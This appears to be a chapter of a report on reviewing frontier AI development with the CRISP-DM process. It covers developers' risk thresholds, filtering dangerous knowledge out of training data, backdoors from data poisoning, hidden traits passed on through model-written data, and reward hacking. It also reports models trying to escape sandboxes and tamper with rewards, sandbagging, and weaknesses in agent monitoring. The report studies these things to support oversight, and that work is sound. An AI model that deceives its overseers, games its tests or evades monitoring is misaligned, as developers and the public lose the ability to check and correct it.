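With such documents, application review could work well for common uses such as coding, where the developer can state its assumptions and each customer can check them. But it would miss people who steal the weights or ask a general chat assistant for help with a weapon, because they would not submit an application for review. The developer also has to make the decision to train before many customers know what they will build.

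### Intended purpose in EU law

The law could require someone to state a purpose, as the European Union's AI Act of 2024 does for many AI systems. A system's intended purpose is the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must assess the risks of using it for that purpose and consider misuse that it could reasonably foresee. The intended purpose is close to CRISP-DM's bounded goal, except that the law requires it.

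A frontier developer could also declare a purpose, such as "help with writing and programming", but this would not remove the model's other abilities. EU legislators instead defined a general-purpose AI model by its generality, meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build it into many kinds of system. The provider must document the model and tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do. Rules based on purpose still apply when one of those companies builds the model into a high-risk system.

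Because the most capable models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, their providers must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Developers plan their computing well ahead, so they can usually tell before training whether a model will exceed that threshold.

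But a reviewer can't work out what could go wrong from an amount of computing. Providers who sign the code of practice that accompanies the Act must address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. EU law therefore uses a list of outcomes to prevent in place of a purpose, as the developers' own policies do. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its safety policy, counts the Act's codes of practice among the measures that have started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk.

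### From a threat to a required argument

To turn a feared outcome into a criterion reviewers can use, a developer starts with a threat model, then works out what abilities an AI model would need to make the threat realistic. That level of ability is a capability threshold, and beyond it the developer needs stronger protections or a stronger argument for safety.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out these steps in detail. The policy is voluntary, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. In simplified form, its thresholds and arguments are as follows:

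| Threat | Capability threshold | What a developer should argue |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Models can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them | Using the developer's products or stealing the weights will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
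| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | A well-funded team could use a model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds | The same, to a higher standard that covers well-funded and well-staffed attackers |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend | People rely heavily on models that have wide access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act alone and deceive | Models will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe |
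| Automated research | Models can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-level research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI | Neither outside users, including those backed by powerful states, nor malicious insiders will become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

In the first row, the threat model is that a few people with ordinary training build a known weapon with a model's help. The threshold specifies who those people are and how much help matters, which gives evaluators something to test. If the model may have crossed it, the developer has to explain why the weapon is still unlikely to be built. Anthropic expects the explanation to include evidence that users cannot easily bypass the safeguards, as well as precautions against theft of the weights.

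A list like this partly replaces the missing goal. A developer can exclude some virology papers because they bear on a listed threat, design tests around a threshold, and approve a model based on an argument. The arguments also consist of narrower claims, as nuclear safety cases do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains eight main claims about the threat from misaligned models. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

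The approval link remains the weakest. Anthropic presents the arguments in the table as recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following them on its own. It expects to keep meeting the standards for known weapons and for misaligned models but does not guarantee that it will. Its first policy was firmer. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level.

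In version 3.0, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but the change means that failing a review gate has no automatic consequence. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. They can stop a model, and Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in some circumstances.

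OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model with "high" capability in one of these areas needed sufficient safeguards before release, and a model with "critical" capability also needed them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 used "critical capability levels" for risks that included harmful manipulation. Once a model had reached a relevant level, the framework called for a review of its safety case before an external launch. For advanced AI research abilities, it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use.

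OpenAI's distinction is the most useful of these for a review before training because it makes some safeguards a condition of continuing development. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks both had thresholds for cyberattacks, but the table in Anthropic's current policy has no separate threshold for them.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

The last row of the table is the hardest to turn into a measurement. For now, Anthropic assesses only research on AI itself, partly because it is easier to measure than research in other fields. There are two ways to meet the threshold.

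One threshold is met when models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of 5. If, hypothetically, the research staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all of their work for $4 billion would meet the threshold, but models that needed $10 billion would not. Allowing for a higher cost makes sense in a warning system because a company might pay extra for faster research, and the cost could fall later.

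The other way is for AI progress to accelerate dramatically, which requires the rate at which AI capabilities improve to double. Anthropic compares the rate with what it would expect if AI did not contribute significantly to research, and with the fastest progress it has seen without such a contribution over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

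Doubling the rate here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and makes algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold improvement. Doubling the rate would therefore give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in one year, not an 18-fold one.

The example also shows how much automated research might have to contribute. If computing power still grew only 3-fold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year to reach 81, making three normal years of progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grew 9-fold, the total would also be 81, but half of the acceleration would come from extra computing power. The policy gives no figure for how much of the doubling has to come from automation, so reviewers could disagree about whether this second case counts.

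Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026, soon after publishing it, because some readers of version 3.0 could not tell whether the doubling referred to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. It specified that it meant capabilities. The two differ because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

Even with a clearer definition, people assessing the same company reached different conclusions. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had not yet met the threshold but was less confident of this than before, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. METR then reviewed the relevant section of the report, with access to a private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those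 models had already crossed the threshold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article about the threshold, reports METR's calculation that the private figures implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold. Applied to the 9-fold baseline in the policy's example, that factor means a 76-fold improvement in a year instead of 81-fold. Probably nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded in early November that it had been. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the private report.

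Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

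On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In the filing, which Zinner quotes, the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns where the company's research is heading rather than any single model.

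The policy allows this because Anthropic can count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. This is valuable for a review before training, since a threshold that depended only on finished models would always come too late for the decision to train them. Zinner points out that by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already over. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had in the past noticed such an acceleration only after it happened. The drawback is that reviewers have to judge a forecast, and Anthropic has not published enough of its evidence for outsiders to judge this one.

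It is also unclear what the determination changed. In the filing, Anthropic said that it was still evaluating the implications. At this threshold, it plans ambitious research on security, comprehensive records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. It also plans to publish its findings, subject to external review. These measures are sensible, but none of them is a decision about whether to start the next training run, so a reviewer who wanted to use this threshold as a gate would have to add that decision.

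### What a list of dangers leaves open

A bounded goal gives reviewers a standard for judging unexpected failures. If the bank's model stops working for a reason nobody foresaw, departures will rise and the bank can notice. Reviewers who work from a list of dangers test for those dangers and can miss others. RobotCorp's team began with scheming because a safety case for it already existed. The team later compared its argument with British government guidance on insider threats and found several dangers it had missed. An AI agent might influence employees for the worse, make a malicious employee more skilled, or help someone else gain access to systems and data.

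The comparison suggests that reviewers can easily check any list against one written in another field for another purpose. Another developer's list may also help, as the difference over cyberattacks shows. Anthropic also makes completeness a separate claim. One of the eight claims about misaligned models in its August *Risk Report* is that "threat modeling is sufficient". No test can prove this, but stating it openly lets reviewers challenge it. The list deliberately covers only catastrophic risks and leaves lesser harms to Anthropic's other policies.

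Vague thresholds are a more immediate problem for anyone running a review. Anthropic admits that its pre-set capability levels proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of its quick biology tests, so the tests no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low, but they are not enough to show that it is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

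In these cases, Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. A developer could turn that practice into a rule by deciding before training what an ambiguous result will mean. It might agree to treat a threshold as crossed unless the evidence rules that out, and to state which evidence would be enough. This would prevent the developer from choosing the more convenient reading after it has paid for the model, though it would not make the threshold more precise. The developer would also have to apply expensive safeguards to some harmless models or delay them for further tests.

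Even a precise threshold would not settle how much benefit justifies a risk. CRISP-DM includes a cost-benefit analysis, preferably in money, which compares the project's cost with its value to the business. This is fairly simple for the bank because it pays the costs and receives the benefits. A frontier developer and its customers receive many of a new model's benefits, but a catastrophe could affect people who never used it.

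Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, but it sets no ratio between them and no maximum probability of disaster. The company may also argue that its models add little to the risks that other developers' models already create. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the decision, but they too have no standard for deciding.

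A number would not necessarily solve this. RobotCorp's team set a target of 1 in 10,000 for its main safety claim and then listed the target among the weaknesses of its own case, because nobody had shown where it came from. Still, a number or a plainly worded limit is easier for others to challenge than a general assurance that the benefits are worth it.

Heron's review sheet compares Heron with Wren instead of defining acceptable risk. "No better than Wren" at helping a novice make a biological weapon is a much easier criterion to test than "acceptably safe", but it works only if Wren's risk was acceptable. Wren's developer may have accepted that risk when fewer people used its models, or in return for benefits that Heron would barely increase. Before training starts, the head of safety should therefore record who accepted Wren's risk, on what grounds, and whether those grounds apply to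 Heron.

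## Reviewing the training data

Once "no better than Wren" is the criterion, Heron's reviewers can start on the data. CRISP-DM splits data work into data understanding and data preparation. One review can cover both, because a frontier developer works at a scale that requires automated tools for both and the results are hard to judge separately.

Chapman and colleagues want data that are relevant, complete and correct. An accurate protocol for growing a dangerous virus could meet all three criteria, and its accuracy would make it more harmful. A safety reviewer also has to check whether a model could learn things from the data that it should not know, and whether anyone has tampered with the data.

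### What a developer could show and what it publishes

Most of the documents that CRISP-DM requires have a useful equivalent:

| CRISP-DM output | What the bank's analysts would record | What a frontier developer could show a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Collection report | Where the records came from, how the team got them and any problems | Each source, when the developer collected it, who could have altered it, and which sources are new since the last model |
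| Quality report | Gaps and errors, and how common they are | How often each filter misses harmful documents or removes harmless ones, by language and type of document |
| Reasons for inclusion and exclusion | Which records and fields the team used, and why | The threat behind each filter, the rule for removing a document, and any risky material kept because it was useful |
| Cleaning report | What the team did about errors, and how this might affect the results | How much each filter removed, with samples from both sides of the cut-off, and the effect on small test models |
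| Generated records | New records, such as those for customers who bought nothing | Text written by other models, with the name of the model and its instructions, and the tasks for reinforcement learning |

Developers publish far less than this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 has more than 300 pages but covers the training data in a few short paragraphs. It lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It mentions "deduplication and classification" among the cleaning methods but doesn't say what the classifiers looked for or how much they removed. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the release, lists training data among the things Anthropic did not disclose.

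OpenAI published a summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content under the EU's AI Act. The form uses broad size bands, and OpenAI selected the top ones for text (more than 10 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words) and images (more than a billion). OpenAI describes the text as filtered for quality and safety. In its safety overview, it also lists pre-training data composition among the areas where it improved the model's alignment, but readers cannot check that from size bands.

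A developer can truthfully report that it filtered its training data for safety even if none of its filters targets weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which is more specific than most, states that Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal information, and removed duplicates to reduce memorisation. They left filters for individual harms to future models.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) complains that several frontier developers mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how, how much, or how they knew it had worked. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 descriptions of their filtering have the same gaps. Reviewers who see only public documents can't use these descriptions to support a claim like Heron's.

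### Removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether removing a subject from the training data keeps a model from learning it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter started with a list of terms drawn from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. Any document with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data, as did over 90 per cent of all the documents filtered.

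The strict version of the filter removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main dataset. The researchers also tried a milder version on the smaller dataset used at the end of training. A second model read the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones, which cut removals from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent. Running the filter took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

The researchers then tested the models on biology questions, a harmless proxy for knowledge of weapons. They first had to fix the test, because a model could get 46 per cent of the original four-choice questions right by picking the longest answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version that did not show the choices together. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities.

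Next, the researchers tried to undo the filter's effect through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. They used up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

This resistance matters even if nobody outside the company will ever fine-tune the model. If a model has knowledge but refuses to reveal it or sandbags, a little fine-tuning will often bring the knowledge out. If that takes thousands of steps, the model probably never had it. A fine-tuning test therefore gives Heron's reviewers better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge than a low quiz score does.

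Filtering is weaker evidence of safety for a model whose weights are public. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would now cost less than $100 in computing. That assumes the attacker already has suitable data, which may be the greater obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset and tests they borrowed cost over $200,000 to make, but a determined group could pay that, and would have to do so only once.

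Two later studies bear on the assumption in Heron's review sheet that filtering affects large models as it affects small ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered training data to remove medical knowledge, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens. An unfiltered model could match the largest document-filtered model on medical text with about a thirtieth of the computing, and the largest token-filtered model with less than one seven-thousandth. Both methods worked better as the models grew.

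Maiwald and colleagues saw the same trend in models trained on protein sequences with viral proteins removed. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size, up to the largest model at 3 billion parameters. But fine-tuning on the removed proteins closed the gap for about $80 at most.

These results support Heron's assumption, although the models were far smaller than a frontier model. They are weaker evidence for the developer's claim that a larger, filtered model will be no better than a smaller, unfiltered one, because the researchers compared filtered and unfiltered models of the same size. In the protein study, filtered models still got better at predicting the effects of viral mutations as they grew, with 36 per cent of the improvement seen in unfiltered models. By my reading of those figures, the largest filtered model beat the smallest unfiltered one.

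 The smallest models had started about level, with or without the filter. Heron's first checkpoint still needs the biology test.

Reviewers should also ask about two gaps that filtering leaves. First, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a model with web search may be able to use information that was filtered out of its training data. Second, filtering seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing tendencies. Models can pick up a toxic style or a habit of helping with harmful requests from many kinds of text, and earlier studies found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering works better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

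The filter is good evidence for a safety claim when the danger lies in specialised knowledge, fine-tuning does not quickly restore that knowledge, and users cannot easily supply it. Heron's claim about novices and biological weapons partly meets these conditions, but a claim that Heron will not deceive its users would not meet them.

### Why a small percentage of bad data is no comfort

Someone may also deliberately add harmful documents to the training data, which is called data poisoning. One aim is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor because they do not contain the trigger.

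In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker needs to control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more clean data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each dataset that were designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

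Inserting 100 poisoned documents into the training data did not create a backdoor, but inserting 250 did in models of every size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to whether the attack succeeded.

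A filter that misses only a small percentage of poisoned documents may therefore still let through enough to matter. If it missed 3 per cent of 10,000, for example, 300 would get through.

Reading a sample would not help much either. Suppose a dataset has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and reviewers read 100,000 at random. They would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing even one poisoned document, and they would still have to recognise it.

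Souly and colleagues did not show that such an attack would work on a released model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, further training on clean data weakened a similar backdoor, and they did not test whether backdoors survive realistic post-training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that comments planted in public discussions shifted which of two names a model preferred. The results offer some reassurance, because after fine-tuning the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the shift, but models with roughly ten to twenty times as many parameters kept less than 15 per cent.

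The share of bad data does matter for some attacks. In the propaganda study, the smallest model's preference rose by 3 percentage points when the comments made up 0.001 per cent of the tokens, and by almost 19 points at 0.1 per cent. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study of hidden attitudes in fine-tuning data, found that 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had as much effect as 4,000 out of 10,000. Reviewers should ask for both the number and the share of documents that an outsider could have written or changed. The collection report is the natural place for these figures because it covers sources, whose history may be easier to check than their contents.

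### Why reading samples is not enough

Text written by another model can carry a problem that no reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then becomes more likely to say cats when asked for its favourite animal.

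Cloud and colleagues found this transfer when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. According to the summary of later work in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the transfer depends on a few tokens that teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. To a human reader, each of these tokens looks like an ordinary number.

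Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues reproduced the effect with more animals but call it fragile. It depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, and vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50 per cent when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, but in 13 per cent without those instructions. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

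By contrast, *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that a more worrying trait could spread from a teacher model to its students. The researchers made a teacher model cheat at a chess game it could win only by hacking, then had it generate number sequences. Students trained on these numbers tried to hack in 58 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for the original model. Students trained on numbers from teachers that had not been made to cheat tried to hack in at most 7 per cent.

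The chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, which contain more information than the text. But text alone was enough in another experiment, where a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27 to 60 per cent after it trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. Dubiński and colleagues also used LoRA and say the amount of transfer is sensitive to the set-up, so their results do not resolve Nief and colleagues' objection about full training.

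It is also unclear whether subliminal learning works only between models that share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. But Draganov and colleagues, using more varied text, passed hidden attitudes between model families, including to a Llama 3.1 model. None of the 11 data checks they tried reliably prevented this.

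For now, reviewers should treat hidden traits as a plausible risk of unknown size. A clean sample should count as evidence about visible content only, so reviewers can also ask which model wrote the text, what instructions that model had, whether it shares a base with the model in training, and what its own safety tests found. Draganov and colleagues recommend recording where data came from and auditing the trained model, although their audits caught only some of the affected models.

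### Data that arrive after training has begun

Heron's review sheet assumes that nobody adds data after the review. This cannot hold throughout development, because post-training needs new examples and tasks. As in CRISP-DM, the team will return to data preparation, and the safety review must then be repeated.

If Heron's developer uses Wren to write biology explanations for Heron's training data, some of the knowledge the filter removed may return, because Wren learned from unfiltered data. The developer should run the same filter on the new text and record Wren as its source. Hidden traits are a particular concern when one version of Heron writes training text for another, since both come from the same base model.

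In reinforcement learning, the training data includes the model's attempts at its tasks, which do not exist until training is under way. Reviewers can inspect the tasks beforehand and ask, for example, whether a set of programming tasks will also teach the model to break into computers, or whether the answer to any task is in a file the model can open. They can see what the model does with the tasks only by reading its attempts during the run.

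Anthropic does something like this. For Mythos 5, it sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of the reinforcement learning and had two older Claude models summarise them and flag surprising or concerning behaviour. Researchers checked the summaries at many points during training. The review found cases where the model recovered reference solutions from leftover files or chose its answer by guessing what a hidden test would catch. In a card puzzle, its reasoning gradually became unreadable. Anthropic found no clear deception and no sign of unexpected coherent goals.

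This is the most substantial data review in the system card, and it covers material that hardly counts as data in CRISP-DM's sense. Its weakness is that researchers relied on summaries by older models, so they could miss whatever those models missed. Anthropic also describes the review as a guide to what to look for in the model's behaviour. To make it a review gate, Anthropic would have to say which findings would lead it to remove a task from training or stop the run. Faults in the scoring belong to the review of the training run.

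### Scale, secrecy and the cost of starting again

Nobody can read 10 trillion tokens, but an automated filter can process them with fairly little computing power. O'Brien and colleagues' filter took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips. If the time grows in proportion to the data, 10 trillion tokens would take about four weeks on the same chips, and a frontier developer has many more. Expert judgement is scarcer than computing power. Someone has to decide which biology is dangerous, label examples and check the filter in every language, which is where Heron's developer fell short.

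Secrecy is harder to overcome. A detailed account of a filter could help competitors and show attackers what gets through, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had removed. These risks justify limiting who sees the records, but not keeping them from reviewers. The developer could give full access to an internal team outside the training department, or to outsiders under a confidentiality agreement. It could then publish the threats each filter covers, the measured error rates and the reviewers' conclusion without revealing the word lists.

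The main reason to hold the review early is that retraining is expensive. Rathi and Radford argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. If reviewers find a serious problem after pre-training, the developer may avoid a full restart by returning to a checkpoint saved before the bad data was used, but only if it has recorded the order of the training data.

A newer technique might make late discoveries easier to deal with. Maiwald and colleagues describe methods that confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before release. The developer could also keep a complete version for trusted users. Reviewers would then have to check that the removal had worked and that the complete version was secure.

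A developer with a doubtful but useful source could also leave it until late in the run, so that going back would waste less computing. But if the source is poisoned and nobody notices, any backdoor it creates may be more likely to persist. Souly and colleagues found that clean training gradually weakened a backdoor, and a source used at the end would have little clean training after it.

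## Reviewing the training run

With its data approved, Heron's developer can begin the phase CRISP-DM calls modelling. All four tasks in this phase have counterparts in frontier development, and the rule of designing the test before building the model is worth keeping. The building task needs the most change, because a frontier model can do damage during training.

| CRISP-DM task | The bank | A frontier developer | What a reviewer can check |
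|---|---|---|---|
| Select technique | Choose a decision tree or a neural network | Choose the architecture, the size and what reinforcement learning will reward | The reasons for each choice, and whether a model could earn the rewards by cheating |
| Generate test design | Hold back some customers' records | Write an evaluation plan | The tests, their timing and the results that would stop the run |
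| Build model | Fit the model and record the settings | Pre-train and post-train for weeks or months | Logs, monitoring alerts and departures from the plan |
| Assess model | Rank the models by their errors | Test checkpoints for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour | Scores, compared with the plan and the forecast |

### Choosing what to reward

The bank's choice of technique mainly affects how accurate its model is and how easily people can understand it. For a frontier model, the choice of rewards probably matters most to safety. Each reinforcement learning task comes in an environment that also contains the tools and scoring. If the scoring has a loophole, training reinforces behavior that exploits it, which researchers call reward hacking.

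Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company trained a model on 80 of its own environments that models had exploited in real training runs or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox (the isolated computing environment it worked in) and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models all misbehaved less. Flawed environments made up a far larger share of this training than they would of a real run, so it is unclear how much harm a few of them do. But the experiment is good evidence that cheating learned in one task can show up in very different ones.

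Reviewers should therefore check the environments before the run, and Anthropic's experience suggests that this is a lot of work. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and flagged over 10 per cent for problems that included reward hacking and broken tasks. Every repaired environment had to pass a new certification before it could enter another training run. This comes close to a proper review gate, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms. Heron's developer should record who dismissed each warning and why.

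### Fixing the test before training

An evaluation plan lists the tests, the checkpoints to be tested, the results that would stop the run, and the methods evaluators will use to get the model's best performance. The developer should settle all this before training, when it does not yet know which tests the model will pass.

Evaluators can easily neglect these methods. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Without such techniques, a score may understate what a determined user could get the model to do.

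Even a well-designed test loses its value if the developer keeps adjusting the model against it. Chapman and colleagues tell analysts to repeat building and assessing until they believe they have found the best model, so the test influences their choice in each round. Suppose Heron's biology test has 200 questions and Wren scored 45 per cent on it. The developer trains 20 versions of Heron, each with a true score of 50 per cent. On 200 questions, luck typically moves a score by about 3.5 percentage points either way. If the luck is independent for each version, the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 43 per cent on average. The developer picks that version and reports that Heron is no better than Wren, although this is not true of any of the 20 versions. On new questions, the chosen version would score about 50 per cent.

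Training directly on a measure can make it even less reliable. Anthropic used a reward meant to encourage honesty, but the model learned to earn it by adding too many disclaimers and caveats, so a high score was no longer good evidence of honesty. OpenAI found a more general version of the problem when it gave models invented documents about what their grader rewarded. Reinforcement learning mainly made a model more sensitive to the grader's preferences, and its honesty in alignment tests depended on what it believed those preferences were.

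Heron's developer should therefore keep two sets of tests. Engineers can use the first as often as they like to improve the model. A separate team keeps the second and uses it only at review gates, much as AMLAS requires verification data to be kept from developers. If engineers change the model because of a result from the second set, the test that produced it has become part of development, and the separate team needs to replace it.

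A fixed plan could also stop reviewers from following up a danger that nobody foresaw. They should be free to add tests during the run, but dropping a test or relaxing a limit should require the head of safety's approval. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and adversarial auditing, in which auditors look for bad behaviour. Auditors who can invent new tests are harder to optimise against than a fixed list of questions.

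### Forecasting a model's abilities

Before the run, the developer also has to estimate what the model will be able to do in order to decide which protections to put in place. To allow for errors, Anthropic's first safety policy tried to ensure that a model that passed the tests would remain below the dangerous level even with six times the effective computing power.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer. It could not make such predictions confidently, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead of measuring the buffer. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

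A model's average error in predicting the next token falls along a fairly smooth curve as computing power and data increase, so developers can forecast it well from smaller training runs. But a small drop in that error could leave the model's hacking ability almost unchanged or improve it greatly, and reinforcement learning adds abilities that the curve does not cover.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that forecasts of dangerous abilities are still poor. In *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, Yang writes that chief executive Sam Altman said abilities had improved faster than researchers expected. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI already had tools that could detect what a model intended to do but, having underestimated the system, did not use them in the evaluation from which its agents attacked Hugging Face.

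A forecast is still useful if the developer writes it down and checks it. Heron's developer might predict that the first checkpoint will score between 25 and 32 per cent on the biology test. A score of 40 per cent would still be below Wren's, so the condition on the original review sheet would not be met. But the developer would have learned that it doesn't understand how quickly this ability is growing, which is a good reason to reopen the decision before the next checkpoint.

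### Models that act during training

While the bank is building its model, the model only turns old records into predictions, and a bad prediction affects nobody. CRISP-DM can therefore leave the model's effects on the world to deployment, its last phase. But during reinforcement learning, a frontier model writes and runs code, uses tools and sometimes has network access, so its mistakes can have consequences before anyone has approved it for use.

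Heron's safety case needs a separate claim for this period, such as "Nothing Heron does during training will affect a system outside its sandbox." The evidence would come from monitoring, attempts to break out of the sandbox and checks on its network connections. The argument should not rely on a single barrier. After incidents in July 2026, Anthropic found that its evaluations had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls designed so that one compromised service alone does not give a model internet access. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed containment in sandboxes as the company's main protection during research.

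Monitoring should catch what these barriers miss. Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, an outside review published in October 2026, found several new weaknesses in the monitoring as it stood in July. OpenAI has acknowledged that its earlier monitoring did not cover every training run in which models used tools, and says it has since extended the coverage.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, followed by a human response. The system, announced in August, starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI requires the system for all reinforcement learning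 and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as its earlier Sol model.

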